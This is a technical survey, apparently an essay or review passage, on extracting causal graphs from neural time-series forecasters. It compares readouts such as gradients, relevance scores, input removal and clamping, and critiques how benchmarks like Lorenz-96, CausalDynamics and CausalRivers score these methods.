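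Training GCD on the chemical plant data took 72 seconds, compared with 114 for the separate networks of Tank and colleagues. Judging by the times per epoch, the 72 seconds covers a single training run of about 2,000 epochs. GCD's significance test retrains the model on every surrogate dataset, so 20 surrogates would bring the total to about 25 minutes.

Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems*, apply a Jacobian readout to a transformer that also receives each variable's position. The method reached an F1 of 0.99 on Lorenz-96 with 128 variables. But the variables in Lorenz-96 lie on a circle and each responds only to close neighbours, so their positions are a strong hint about the true graph. When the researchers replaced the position-based grouping of variables with a fixed grouping that ignored position, F1 fell to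 0.77.

### Relevance scores from a transformer

Wang and colleagues do without any penalty in their main experiments, which makes them a better test of whether forecasting alone is enough. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Standardise the series and train a transformer to predict the next values. Every past value of every series is a separate input token, with labels for its series and its time.
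2. For each prediction, calculate the relevance of each past value: the value itself multiplied by a derivative. The derivative comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which modifies the usual rules at attention and normalisation layers to reduce noise.
3. Average the absolute relevance over many time points.
4. For each target, keep the k inputs with the highest averages.

For |x|, the relevance is x times its sign, which averages 0.80 for a standard normal series, so this readout also detects the edge.

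Relevance can rank edges differently from the squared derivative in their theorem. Suppose a forecast depends on two standard normal inputs. Its slope in the first is 1 when that input is within half a standard deviation of its mean and 0 otherwise. Its slope in the second is 0.3 everywhere. The first input has the larger average squared derivative (0.38 against 0.09) but the smaller average relevance (0.09 against 0.24), because relevance gives little weight to moments when an input is near its mean. Yet the first input accounts for about twice as much of the forecast's variance as the second.

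The simulated systems had 10 to 100 series, and each series had three causes on average. The recordings were very long, with 50,000, 100,000 or a million time points. The table gives average F1 scores. VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS fit linear models, TCDF uses convolutional networks, and PCMCI used a linear independence test.

| Data | Transformer | PCMCI | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
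| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.97 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 (DYNOTEARS) |
| Monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 (two-series Granger) |
| Piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.34 (DYNOTEARS) |
| Random neural networks, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.37 (two-series Granger) |
| Random neural networks, noise mixed in | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 (two-series Granger) |
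| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.18 (TCDF) |

The transformer always scores close to the best method, which is impressive for a model that nobody designed for causal discovery. The long-lag test also has a nonlinear version, with scores of 0.95 or more, but it probably adds little evidence because most of the competing methods' figures are identical to those in the linear version.

### How the scoring favours the transformer

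Much of the gap in the table comes from the rules for choosing edges. The transformer kept exactly three inputs per target, which was the average number of causes in the simulator. This rule found every real edge on the basic linear data, so no target there can have had more than three causes. None of the competing methods received information about the number of causes.

PCMCI also found every real edge in the linear data, so its low scores come entirely from false edges. It reported about 25 of the 473 absent edges with ten series, and about 2,500 of 49,700 with 100. Both rates are close to 5 per cent, as expected from an uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker detection power in high dimensions, but PCMCI missed no real edges in these data. A stricter threshold, or the same limit of three edges per target, would have removed most of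 the difference.

The full Granger test had an F1 of only 0.32 on the basic linear data because its precision was low. Precision equaled one divided by the number of lags: 0.20 with five lags, 0.10 with ten, 0.04 with 25 and 0.02 with 50. The test evidently reported pairs of series without specifying a lag, and the scoring counted each pair as an edge at every lag. If scored by pairs, the test would have a precision close to 1 and an F1 of about 0.88.

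The nonlinear results are more reliable, but the transformer's advantage in them is smaller than the averages suggest. An uncorrected, linear version of PCMCI scored within 0.05 of the transformer on two of the four nonlinear function types and beat it on a third. The transformer won clearly only on the mixture of piecewise linear and monotonic functions and on the large nonlinear systems.

### Changing graphs and growing samples

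For non-stationary data, Wang and colleagues divided each recording into segments and gave each segment its own random graph. They did not give the model the segment boundaries.

| Functions | Graphs in sequence | 50,000 points | 100,000 points | 1,000,000 points | Best other method at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
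| Linear | 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Nonlinear | 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Nonlinear | 5 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Nonlinear | 10 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

This is the best evidence for the claim that transformers keep improving with more data. A method that fits one graph to the whole recording cannot represent ten different graphs, whereas attention lets a transformer respond differently in different conditions. But the improvement is slow. With a million points split among ten linear graphs, or about 100,000 each, F1 is still only 0.25. Accuracy rose much faster with sample size when each graph differed from the previous one by only a few edges. Including the current segment in the model's input also helped.

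### Hidden variables in the simulations

Wang and colleagues report that the transformer's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.60 as they hid 3, 5 and 10 variables. DYNOTEARS stayed at 0.93 or above. They conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links when variables are hidden.

The conclusion is probably true, but these numbers do not support it. With ten targets and three edges each, the readout always reports 30 edges. Recall stayed at 1.00, so those 30 included every real edge. With ten hidden variables, precision was 0.44, so only about 13 real edges remained between the recorded series. The readout therefore had to include about 17 false edges whatever the model had learned, and 0.60 was close to the highest F1 it could have reached. DYNOTEARS could report fewer edges, so it had no such limit. AUROC, or a threshold based on surrogate data, would have measured the harm from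 hidden variables more fairly.

Their proposed remedy is sensible in any case. They pass the transformer's edges to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden variables. L-PCMCI then has far fewer candidates to test. The combination was substantially more accurate than the transformer alone.

### Attention and pretrained forecasters

The attention weights of a one-layer transformer can be read as a graph, because they roughly determine how much each input token contributes to an output. Wang and colleagues found that these graphs were fairly accurate and similar to those from relevance scores. In deep transformers, whose layers mix the tokens together, attention weights gave little information about the graph.

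Depth still helps with forecasting. On nonlinear and long-lag data, the deep models with a relevance readout recovered the graph better than the shallow ones. Choosing a one-layer model to make its attention readable would reduce accuracy.

Relevance scores tended to be too high for the most recent time steps, even when the real causes were further back. Comparing scores across lags is therefore riskier than comparing the scores of different series at the same lag.

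Using a pretrained forecaster would avoid the need to train a new one. Wang and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a transformer pretrained on many kinds of time series, on three linear datasets that were not in its training data. Its forecasts were good but imperfect, and the causal graphs derived from it were poor. Fine-tuning a small part of the model on the new data improved both. Adding a random label to each series, with no further training, also made the graphs more accurate, apparently because Chronos-2 otherwise distinguishes poorly between the series. Wang and colleagues call such models "noisy zero-shot discoverers" and do not yet recommend them for practical use.

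Chronos-2 also predicts 16 steps at once, and a readout should use only the first, because only that one is a next-step forecast. For a VAR with one lag, a perfect forecast two steps ahead has the coefficients A², which include the indirect edge 1 → 3 in the chain, as they do when sampling is too slow.

### Removing the past of one series

Granger's definition compares two prediction errors, so an obvious readout is to remove one series and measure how much worse the forecasts become. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, do this with one joint network and no retraining. Their network uses dropout, which switches off random hidden units. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but they keep it on to get a range of predictions:

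1. Draw a random set of hidden units to switch off.
2. Measure the error for series i on held-out data, using the past of every series.
3. Set the past of series j to zero and measure the error again, with the same units switched off.
4. Repeat this many times. The score of j → i is the share of repetitions in which removing j made the error larger.

They tested the method on three small graphs with 1,000 time points: a chain, a fork (one series drives two others) and a collider (two series drive a third). One series influenced another through tanh(|x|), which has the same value for x and −x, so a weight product can miss the influence.

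| Graph | AUROC, mean ± standard deviation over three datasets |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.88 ± 0.18 |
| Fork | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Collider | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

With so few edges, one bad dataset is enough to explain the chain's lower score, since two perfect results and one of 0.625 would give exactly these figures. The chain also contains an unusually weak link. The first series raises the second to an average of about 2.6 (if the noise has variance 1), where tanh(|x|) is nearly flat, so changes in the second series have little effect on the third. All the links in the fork and the collider start from a series centred on zero, where the function is steep.

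Setting a series to zero leaves the forecaster's other weights unchanged, whereas Granger's comparison refits them to the remaining series. Suppose the target is 0.5 x_1 + 0.5 x_2 plus noise, and the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Setting x_2 to zero in the finished model raises the error variance by 0.25. A model retrained without x_2 would nearly double the weight of x_1, and its error variance would rise by only about 0.005. Zeroing x_2 overstates its unique contribution about fifty times because it creates a combination that almost never occurs in the data, with x_1 high and x_2 at zero.

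Input dropout is meant to deal with this. In two of their three training variants, Sultan and Ombao also remove random series during training, so the network learns to forecast from incomplete inputs. They found that a well-regularised network could recover the graph of a VAR with three lags even without this step. I expect the step to matter much more when the series are strongly correlated.

The score also doesn't measure how much the result would change with another recording, because all the repetitions use the same held-out data and differ only in the hidden units. If removing a useless series happens to raise the error slightly on those data, nearly every repetition may show the same increase, and the false edge will then score close to 1.

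### Clamping a single value

Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, change one value rather than removing a whole series. Their method works with any trained predictor and needs only its outputs:

1. Run the model on the recorded data and save its predictions.
2. Set series j to an extreme value, usually its maximum, at the first time step only. Run the model again.
3. For every other series, find the largest change in its predictions. Its size is the score, and its timing gives the lag.
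4. Rank the edges. If both directions between two series are present, keep only the stronger one.
5. Choose the number of edges with a criterion similar to BIC, based on the prediction error when the model receives only the chosen causes.

Because the other series keep their recorded values, the change cannot travel through them, so the method measures direct influence. It needs one model run per series, plus one per candidate graph.

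Clamping's main strength is timing. In Lorenz-96, the built-in readout of CausalFormer, a transformer designed for causal discovery, identified the right lag for 40 per cent of the edges it found correctly. With clamping, the figure was 99 per cent. Clamping hardly improved the detection of edges, raising F1 from 0.71 to 0.73.

The choice of forecaster made a larger difference than that, and no readout can recover a dependence that the forecaster has not learned. The same clamping procedure on the same Lorenz-96 data gave an F1 of 0.48 with a multilayer perceptron, 0.50 with a convolutional network and 0.55 with an LSTM.

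Keeping only one direction per pair limits these scores. In Lorenz-96, each series and its next neighbour influence each other. With ten series, the rule therefore discards at least ten of the 40 real edges, counting each series' influence on itself, so F1 cannot exceed 0.86. It would be better to drop the rule for systems with feedback.

A single clamp can also miss an edge by chance. If the forecast is |x_j| and the clamp moves x_j from −2 to its maximum of 2, the forecast doesn't change. If the forecast is x_1 x_2 and x_2 happens to be zero at the moment of the clamp, changing x_1 has no effect, although the squared derivative averaged over many time points would be clearly positive. If series j starts near its maximum, the clamp barely changes it, and all the edges out of j get low scores. Repeating the clamp at many time points and with several values would fix most of this with a moderate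 amount of extra computation.

Clamping an input, like removing it, can give the model unfamiliar inputs. A slowly changing series such as sea temperature may never jump suddenly to its maximum, in which case the model is extrapolating when it responds to such a jump. The predictors in these experiments also received the other series' current values, so an edge may reflect correlation within a time step rather than a forecast.

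### What the methods cost and miss

A forward pass calculates predictions and a backward pass calculates derivatives. For K series, the approximate requirements are:

| Readout | Requires | Cost | Likely to miss or distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | Training a new differentiable model | 1 to K extra backward passes per training step | Weak effects that the penalty suppresses |
| Relevance after training | Access to the model's gradients | K backward passes per batch of data | Effects near an input's mean |
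| Setting a series to zero | Held-out data, preferably input dropout in training | K + 1 forward passes per repetition | The split between correlated series |
| Clamping one value | Only the model's predictions | K + 1 forward passes, plus graph selection | Joint effects and mutual influence |
| Retraining without a series | The ability to train again | K + 1 training runs | Series that others can replace |

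Derivatives have the advantage of being computed at real data points, but they can still describe a direction in which the data never move, as when inputs are exactly dependent. They fail for forecasters built from decision trees, because the predictions change in jumps and their derivative is zero almost everywhere. Removal and clamping both work on these models.

None of these methods solves the problem of hidden common causes. In the earlier example, where an unrecorded series z drives first x and then y, the best forecast of y(t) is 0.5 x(t−1). Derivatives, removal and clamping all correctly show that this forecaster uses x to predict y, but all three yield an edge from x to y that does not exist in the system.

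The word "intervention" can obscure the difference between changing a model's inputs and changing the system it forecasts. Wang and colleagues shifted each input to a model by one standard deviation and found that the changes in its predictions correlated strongly with the relevance scores. Because they did not intervene on the simulated system, this shows only that two ways of reading the same model agree. Redden and colleagues are careful to call their graphs "model-implied", and Yan and colleagues warn that their edges are not interventional effects.

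### How far the two conclusions conflict

Lade and colleagues looked inside a forecaster for a causal discovery method that required no extra work, and concluded that there was none. Wang and colleagues call causal discovery a by-product of learning to forecast. These claims can't both be true in general, but the experiments behind them hardly overlap.

Lade and colleagues tested one readout, the weight product, and never calculated a gradient. Wang and colleagues never tested the weight product, and their results with attention in deep models are a reason not to read a network's internal numbers directly. The two papers' findings agree on that point and also, perhaps unintentionally, that the architecture matters less than the titles suggest. A linear bottleneck did as well as Mamba, and in many of Wang and colleagues' settings a convolutional network did about as well as their transformer.

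The shortest of Wang and colleagues' simulated recordings had 50,000 points, about 26 times as many as the longest recording that Lade and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues describe transformers as "sample-hungry". They also tested on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic series with known graphs and 19,200 points each. For that test they switched to a one-layer transformer with a penalty on its gradients, so those results are not evidence about an ordinary forecaster. The table shows AUROC.

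| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, gradient penalty | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Two-layer perceptron, gradient readout | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Jacobian penalty of Zhou and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GCD | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The table is good evidence that gradient readouts work, but rather poor evidence that transformers have an advantage over simpler models, because a simple perceptron beat the transformer on two of the three datasets.

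Sample size cannot fully explain the Mamba model's AUROC of 0.722 on Lorenz-96, since GCD had a perfect score on more series and fewer points. GCD has a different readout, architecture and penalty, and any of these could be responsible. Calculating the average squared derivatives of the same trained Mamba models would show whether the readout is responsible, and would take little compute. If the AUROC rose to about 0.97, the models had learned the structure and the weight product had missed it. If it stayed near 0.72, the models had not learned the structure, and no readout would help.

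I suspect both problems are present. Mamba's data-dependent layers are a good reason to distrust the weight product. But Lade and colleagues' bottleneck also forecast worse than Lasso, and a poor forecaster's gradients describe the wrong function.

### Choosing a readout

If a linear model forecasts as well as a neural network on held-out data, the linear model's coefficients are the better choice. They equal that model's derivatives, take almost no compute to obtain, and come with standard errors.

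If the network forecasts clearly better and can be retrained, a gradient penalty is the best-supported choice, especially with a few thousand time points or fewer. A reasonable starting point is a small perceptron trained on standardised series, using squared or absolute derivatives at each time point and a separate score for each lag.

For a model that nobody can retrain, a reasonable approach is to average the squared derivatives over held-out data. Wang and colleagues found that ranking the inputs within each sample and then averaging the ranks gave less noisy results than averaging raw scores. They also found that when some series have many causes and others few, keeping the strongest edges in the whole graph works better than keeping the same number for each target.

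When only the predictions are available, or the model is not differentiable, an analyst can clamp each series at many time points, using values that occur in the data near those times. Changes of ordinary size are safer than jumps to the maximum.

When inputs are strongly correlated, it also helps to retrain the forecaster without each of them and then without the whole group, as described earlier. Retraining is slow, but it is the only method here that lets the forecaster use the remaining series to make up for what was removed, as Granger's definition requires.

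## Testing a readout against baselines and known graphs

Analysts usually test a readout by comparing its edges with a known graph. The score means little without the scores of simpler methods on the same data. It can also mislead if some of the "known" edges are doubtful, or if the graph behind simulated data can be recovered from something as simple as the variance of each series.

### Tuned linear baselines

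Linear regression is the natural baseline for the weight product because a wide linear bottleneck learns the same coefficients. Lade and colleagues compared their bottleneck with tuned versions of ordinary least squares, ridge regression, Lasso and reduced-rank regression. They simulated 48 settings, with 10 or 20 series, 150 or 300 time points and up to eight lags. In each setting, they compared the bottleneck with the best baseline.

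| Measure | Bottleneck minus best baseline | Bottleneck wins | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | −0.050 | 6 of 48 | Lasso in 38, reduced-rank regression in 10 |
| Squared forecast error | +0.286 | 0 of 48 | Lasso in 48 |

Comparing the bottleneck with the best of four baselines is a little unfair to it. If all five methods were equally good and differed only by chance, the bottleneck would win about one setting in five, or roughly 10 of 48, so its six wins are weak evidence against it. The comparison with Lasso, the best baseline in 38 settings, is stronger evidence. The bottleneck won at most six of those settings, so Lasso did at least as well in at least 32 of them.

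The forecasting result is clearer, since the bottleneck forecast worse in every comparison. If the series were standardised, the gap of 0.286 is also large, at more than a quarter of each series' variance. The grid therefore cannot show whether a good forecaster's weights would recover the graph.

The gap in AUROC was wider on data modelled on CauseMe, an online collection of benchmark time series, and it grew with the number of series. With 20 series, Lasso scored 0.98 and the bottleneck 0.73. Lade and colleagues describe these data as nonlinear, but a linear method can score 0.98 only if nearly every real edge has a linear effect that the method can detect. The test therefore provides little evidence about influences such as |x|, which a linear model misses.

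The bottleneck beat the linear methods in one mildly nonlinear setting, with 20 series, 300 time points and a nonlinearity parameter of 0.3. It had a higher AUROC than the better of Lasso and reduced-rank regression in 87 per cent of cases, by 0.121 on average. The cases cover nine combinations of bottleneck width and sparsity penalty, with ten seeds each, so 87 per cent presumably means 78 of 90 runs. Lasso was preferable without any nonlinearity, and both methods failed when the nonlinearity parameter was 0.6 or 1.0.

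An improvement of 0.121 is large, but the evidence for it is thin. If the nine combinations shared the same ten simulated datasets, there are only ten independent comparisons. The advantage appeared at one of four strengths of nonlinearity, and nobody has tried other numbers of series or time points. Because of the sparsity penalty, at least some of these bottlenecks were also not trained for prediction alone. Lade and colleagues call the result "a configuration, not a regime", which seems right. Runs with new seeds at strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, with 10 and 30 series, would show whether the advantage extends beyond this configuration.

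### Climate, finance and Lorenz-96

Lade and colleagues then compared nine methods on three further datasets. The climate data are monthly values from 1962 to 2024 of six indices, each summarising a large-scale pattern in the ocean or atmosphere. The finance data are daily returns from June 2018 to December 2025 of ten funds, each covering one sector of the US share market. The third dataset is simulated from Lorenz-96 with F = 10, although Lade and colleagues call it the only real benchmark with unambiguous ground truth.

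The three true climate edges come from the research literature. Two run from El Niño (ENSO) to slower or more distant Pacific patterns, and one runs from the North Atlantic Oscillation to Atlantic sea temperatures. The six finance edges are pairs in which one sector supposedly leads another, and the researchers treat them as soft labels.

The table shows AUROC, with the number of real edges and candidate pairs in the headings. The figures for the Mamba model are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

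| Method | Climate (3 of 30) | Finance (6 of 90) | Lorenz-96 (30 of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.704 | 0.510 | 0.986 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.722 | 0.591 | 0.983 |
| Two-series Granger | 0.605 | 0.498 | 0.979 |
| Lasso | 0.630 | 0.500 | 0.974 |
| Ridge | 0.617 | 0.696 | 0.974 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.901 | 0.552 | 0.968 |
| Bottleneck with several lags | 0.617 | 0.484 | 0.916 |
| Mamba weight product | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.447 ± 0.033 | 0.722 ± 0.031 |
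| PCMCI+ | 0.432 | 0.413 | 0.669 |

A simple formula shows how seriously to take each column. With m real edges and n non-edges, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12 m n))

This is 0.18 for the climate data, 0.12 for finance and 0.06 for Lorenz-96. The best of nine random rankings of the finance edges would score about 0.68 on average, so ridge regression's 0.696 is no evidence that it found any causal structure. The methods or the labels could be at fault.

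For the climate data, the ± 0.021 beside the Mamba score measures only how much the score varies between training runs on the same recording and labels. It leaves out the much larger uncertainty from having just three real edges.

The Lorenz-96 column is the most reliable, with six standard methods scoring between 0.968 and 0.986. Of the 1,800 comparisons between a real edge and a non-edge, PCMCI gets about 25 wrong and the Mamba weight product about 500. The bottleneck with several lags does much better than Mamba, but worse than both Lasso and two-series Granger tests. Since linear regression scores 0.974 here, a high score on this dataset would not show that a neural forecaster had learned anything a linear model could not.

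Two statements about Lorenz-96 in the paper need correcting. Lade and colleagues list 90 edges for it, but the equation for each series is

dx_i/dt = (x_{i+1} − x_{i−2}) x_{i−1} − x_i + F

so each series depends on three others, and ten series have 30 real edges among 90 ordered pairs. If all 90 were real, there would be no non-edges and AUROC would be undefined. They also call the Mamba score the worst on this dataset, although their table gives PCMCI+ only 0.669. That figure is surprising next to 0.986 for plain PCMCI, and it may have more to do with settings or scoring than with the method.

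### How the climate ranking reversed

Two of the six series are the ENSO index, which measures sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, and the Southern Oscillation Index (SOI), which measures a difference in air pressure across the same ocean. When one is high, the other is low. In their first run, Lade and colleagues counted ENSO → SOI and SOI → ENSO as true edges, as many lists of climate links do. They later removed both edges because they decided that the two indices record the same physical signal with opposite sign.

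| Method | AUROC with 6 edges | AUROC with 3 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-series Granger | 0.819 | 0.605 |
| Bottleneck with several lags | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| Lasso | 0.799 | 0.630 |
| Mamba weight product (one run) | 0.792 | 0.864 |
| PCMCI | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| Ridge | 0.729 | 0.617 |

Granger fell from first place to last, and Mamba rose from fourth to first. Each index is an imperfect measurement of the same slowly changing signal, so the past of one helps to predict the other. Most of the methods found these edges easily, but the edges no longer counted as correct after the labels changed.

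The paper describes this as removing two of six edges, which would leave four, but the scores fit three. Six real edges among 30 pairs give 6 × 24 = 144 comparisons, which fits the first column (118/144 is 0.819). Three real edges give 3 × 27 = 81, which fits the second (49/81 is 0.605). So the researchers must have removed three edges, and they do not name the third.

The same fractions show that Mamba gained from the new labels partly because it had ranked the three removed edges lower than the Granger tests did. In the Granger ranking, the three remaining edges can account for at most 49 of the original 118 correct comparisons. The removed edges must account for at least 69 of their possible 72, which puts all three at or near the top. For Mamba, the removed edges account for only 44 to 53, assuming that both columns come from the same trained model.

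The correction also went slightly too far. The new scores are based on 81 comparisons, so the removed edges now count as non-edges, and a method loses points for reporting a relationship that helps prediction. Leaving those pairs out of the scoring would raise Granger's score from 0.605 to between 0.64 and 0.68, although Mamba would still come first. Merging the two indices into one series before training would be even better.

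Even the corrected ranking is fragile, because there are only three real edges among 30 pairs. Moving one of them from first place to last reverses 27 of 81 comparisons and lowers AUROC by 0.33. That would take VAR-LiNGAM from 0.901 to 0.57, below every other method except PCMCI+. The same move on Lorenz-96 lowers AUROC by only 0.03.

To make such problems visible, Lade and colleagues attach a card to every true edge in their benchmark, labelling it as causal, definitional, a proxy or soft. They also recommend recomputing the ranking without each doubtful group of edges, since a single score can hide how much the result depends on a few of them. Suppose a readout ranks the three climate edges 1st, 4th and 24th of 30, for an AUROC of 0.72. Leaving the 24th-ranked edge out of the scoring raises this to 0.96, while leaving out the top-ranked edge instead lowers it to 0.57.

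### When variance gives the graph away

Simulated data avoid doubtful labels, but they can make the graph too easy to find. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that in typical simulations without time order, variance tends to grow from causes to effects, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise. The paper measures this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, counting ties as half. At 1, sorting the variables by increasing variance gives a correct causal order. At 0.5, variance is uninformative, and at 0 the sorted order is exactly reversed.

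The series in the chain 1 → 2 → 3 have variances of 1.33, 3.23 and 6.79. Variance increases along all three paths (1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 1 → 3), so varsortability is 1.

A method can exploit this even if nobody designed it to. Suppose A has variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. Some methods choose the graph with the smallest total squared error. The total is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so these methods correctly choose A → B. Recording A in a unit one tenth as large raises its variance to 100. The total is then 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so the same methods wrongly choose B → A.

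Reisach and colleagues built a deliberately naive baseline on this pattern. It sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, with a penalty that removes weak edges. In their simulated linear graphs, varsortability averaged above 0.94, and the baseline matched leading methods. Once they standardised the data, those methods no longer recovered the graph. Yi, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness when they tested 12 methods under eight violated assumptions in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*. Methods that learn a graph by gradient descent coped with most violations but not with a change of scale.

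Forecasters are partly protected because time order already fixes the direction of a lagged edge. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) extended varsortability to time series by ignoring pairs of series that influence each other in a loop. In random systems of 10 to 100 series, varsortability was about 0.7 for same-step edges but only about 0.55 for lagged ones. DYNOTEARS, which estimates both kinds of edge, had higher F1 scores when varsortability was high, but the gain came from same-step edges. Varsortability barely affected PCMCI+.

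A weight product computed from raw data can still benefit when variance grows along the causal order, because its scores depend on the units of the series. In the chain, going from standardised to original units multiplies the score of the real edge 1 → 2 by 1.56 and that of the absent edge 3 → 1 by 0.44. With variance growing in this way, using raw data therefore lowers the scores of false edges that point backwards.

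The winning team in a 2019 competition exploited this pattern. The task was to recover graphs from climate-like series in the same format as CauseMe, and the team ranked edges by the size of their regression coefficients, which is much the same as ranking them by a weight product. Lohse and Wahl measured varsortability between 0.77 and 0.91 in the realistic climate and weather datasets. Lade and colleagues do not mention standardising their CauseMe-style data, so variance may have helped both Lasso and the bottleneck there.

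### An audit of one benchmark

*Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) checks its own benchmark for this problem. The benchmark has nine graphs of four to eight series, with same-step and lagged edges, and 1,000 time points per recording. On the basic linear data, varsortability for same-step edges averaged 0.93. The paper compares DYNOTEARS with the sorting baseline and with a version of that baseline that orders the series randomly. The table gives F1, averaged over ten recordings of each graph.

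| Method | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order, then regress | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Standardising the data reduced DYNOTEARS' lead over the best competing method from 0.23 to 0.05. It did not change the results for PCMCI with a linear test, VAR-LiNGAM or Granger tests. Correlations and significance tests do not depend on units. For VAR-LiNGAM, the result was partly guaranteed because the benchmark's code standardises the data before fitting.

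The lost shortcut may not fully explain the decline in DYNOTEARS's score. The method assumes that all series have equally strong noise, and standardising breaks that assumption. Lohse and Wahl also mention this explanation. Either way, a score of 0.99 depends on having the data in the right units, which nobody can count on outside a simulation.

The random-order baseline is at least as informative as the drop. It orders the series at random but still scores 0.79, because most of the edges are lagged and only one to three per graph depend on the order. A new readout with an F1 of 0.8 on this benchmark would therefore barely beat random ordering.

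Larger graphs do not solve the problem. In a separate test with 1,000 time points, the sorting baseline's F1 on raw data rose from 0.70 with four series to 0.94 with 32, because longer paths accumulate more variance. On standardised data it fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

Ferdous and Gani also tested the methods on an older generator of theirs, whose equations contain sines, cosines, squares and cubes. On the version with a seasonal cycle, DYNOTEARS scored 0.21 on raw data, even though they had tuned it against the true graph on a separate recording. The random-order baseline scored 0.10. Varsortability was only 0.56, so the difficulty came from the equations, which include squares and other even functions that a linear method can't detect.

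### What standardising leaves behind

Some patterns survive standardisation. In the chain, the past explains 25 per cent of the variance in series 1, 69 per cent in series 2 and 85 per cent in series 3, whatever the units. Sorting the series from least to most predictable therefore also recovers the causal order. This pattern is called R²-sortability. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of drawing random coefficients that avoids such artefacts, including for time series.

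Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are always artefacts. Herman and colleagues regard varsortability as unphysical because it depends on the choice of units. Lohse and Wahl found varsortability above 0.9 in nearly all the datasets from the Causal Chamber, a set of laboratory devices with known causal links, but only 0.07 for extreme flows on the Danube. They conclude that scale may carry real causal information. Even if it does, the relationship between scale and causal order is reversed between the two systems, so using that information requires knowing the direction in advance.

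*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) suggests treating varsortability as an explicit assumption. A practical way to do this for a readout is to report scores on both raw and standardised data. A large difference between the scores shows that the result depends heavily on the units.

### Choosing a benchmark

Lorenz-96 is too easy to separate good methods from one another. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder set of 5,342 simulated graphs. Of these, 585 come from chaotic systems with three variables, 4,745 from larger systems that link such units, and 12 from simplified climate models. Most recordings have 1,000 time steps. Users can add noise, hidden common causes or delays, and can standardise the data, to see which of these makes a readout fail.

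The table gives AUROC for the linked systems. TSCI reconstructs a system's state from delayed copies of each series, and neural Granger is the method of Tank and colleagues.

| Method | Default | Noise | Hidden common cause | Delays | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI+ | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| TSCI | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
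| Neural Granger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No method does well, and when there is a hidden common cause, all of them perform at chance or little better. Standardising the data makes almost no difference, so sorting variables by variance does not seem to help in these systems.

The neural Granger result is hard to reconcile with the method's scores above 0.94 on Lorenz-96 recordings of the same length. A value of 0.50 in every column may mean that the method gave every pair the same score, for instance by returning an empty graph. Ferdous and Gani saw this with two methods at default settings. Counting the edges a method reports would catch an empty graph before anyone concludes that the method cannot find edges.

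Anyone who tests a weight product on CausalDynamics should also leave self-influences out of the scoring. Its graphs come from differential equations, in which a variable's rate of change may not depend on its own value. For example, the Rössler system includes the equation dx/dt = −y − z. A next-step forecaster still needs the last value of x, because x changes only slightly in one step. Herdeanu and colleagues report that the methods they tested found self-influence where none exists, possibly in part for this reason.

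Real data with a trustworthy graph are rare, but rivers provide some because water flows downhill. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected discharge measurements from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, at 15-minute intervals from 2019 to 2023. They drew an edge from each station to the next one downstream, using official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every edge by hand.

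These data have many of the difficulties described in earlier sections. Rain falls on several stations at once and acts as a hidden common cause. The delay between two stations changes with the water level, so no single lag is right all year. Dams and canals disturb the flow.

Most of the tests use small groups of three or five stations. On randomly chosen connected groups of five, a linear Granger method based on a VAR had an AUROC of 0.80, PCMCI 0.65 and DYNOTEARS 0.61. A rule that ignores timing and draws an arrow from each smaller river to each larger one scored 0.75. On groups of five that form a single chain, a version of this rule that links each river only to the next larger one scored 0.77, and the VAR scored 0.75.

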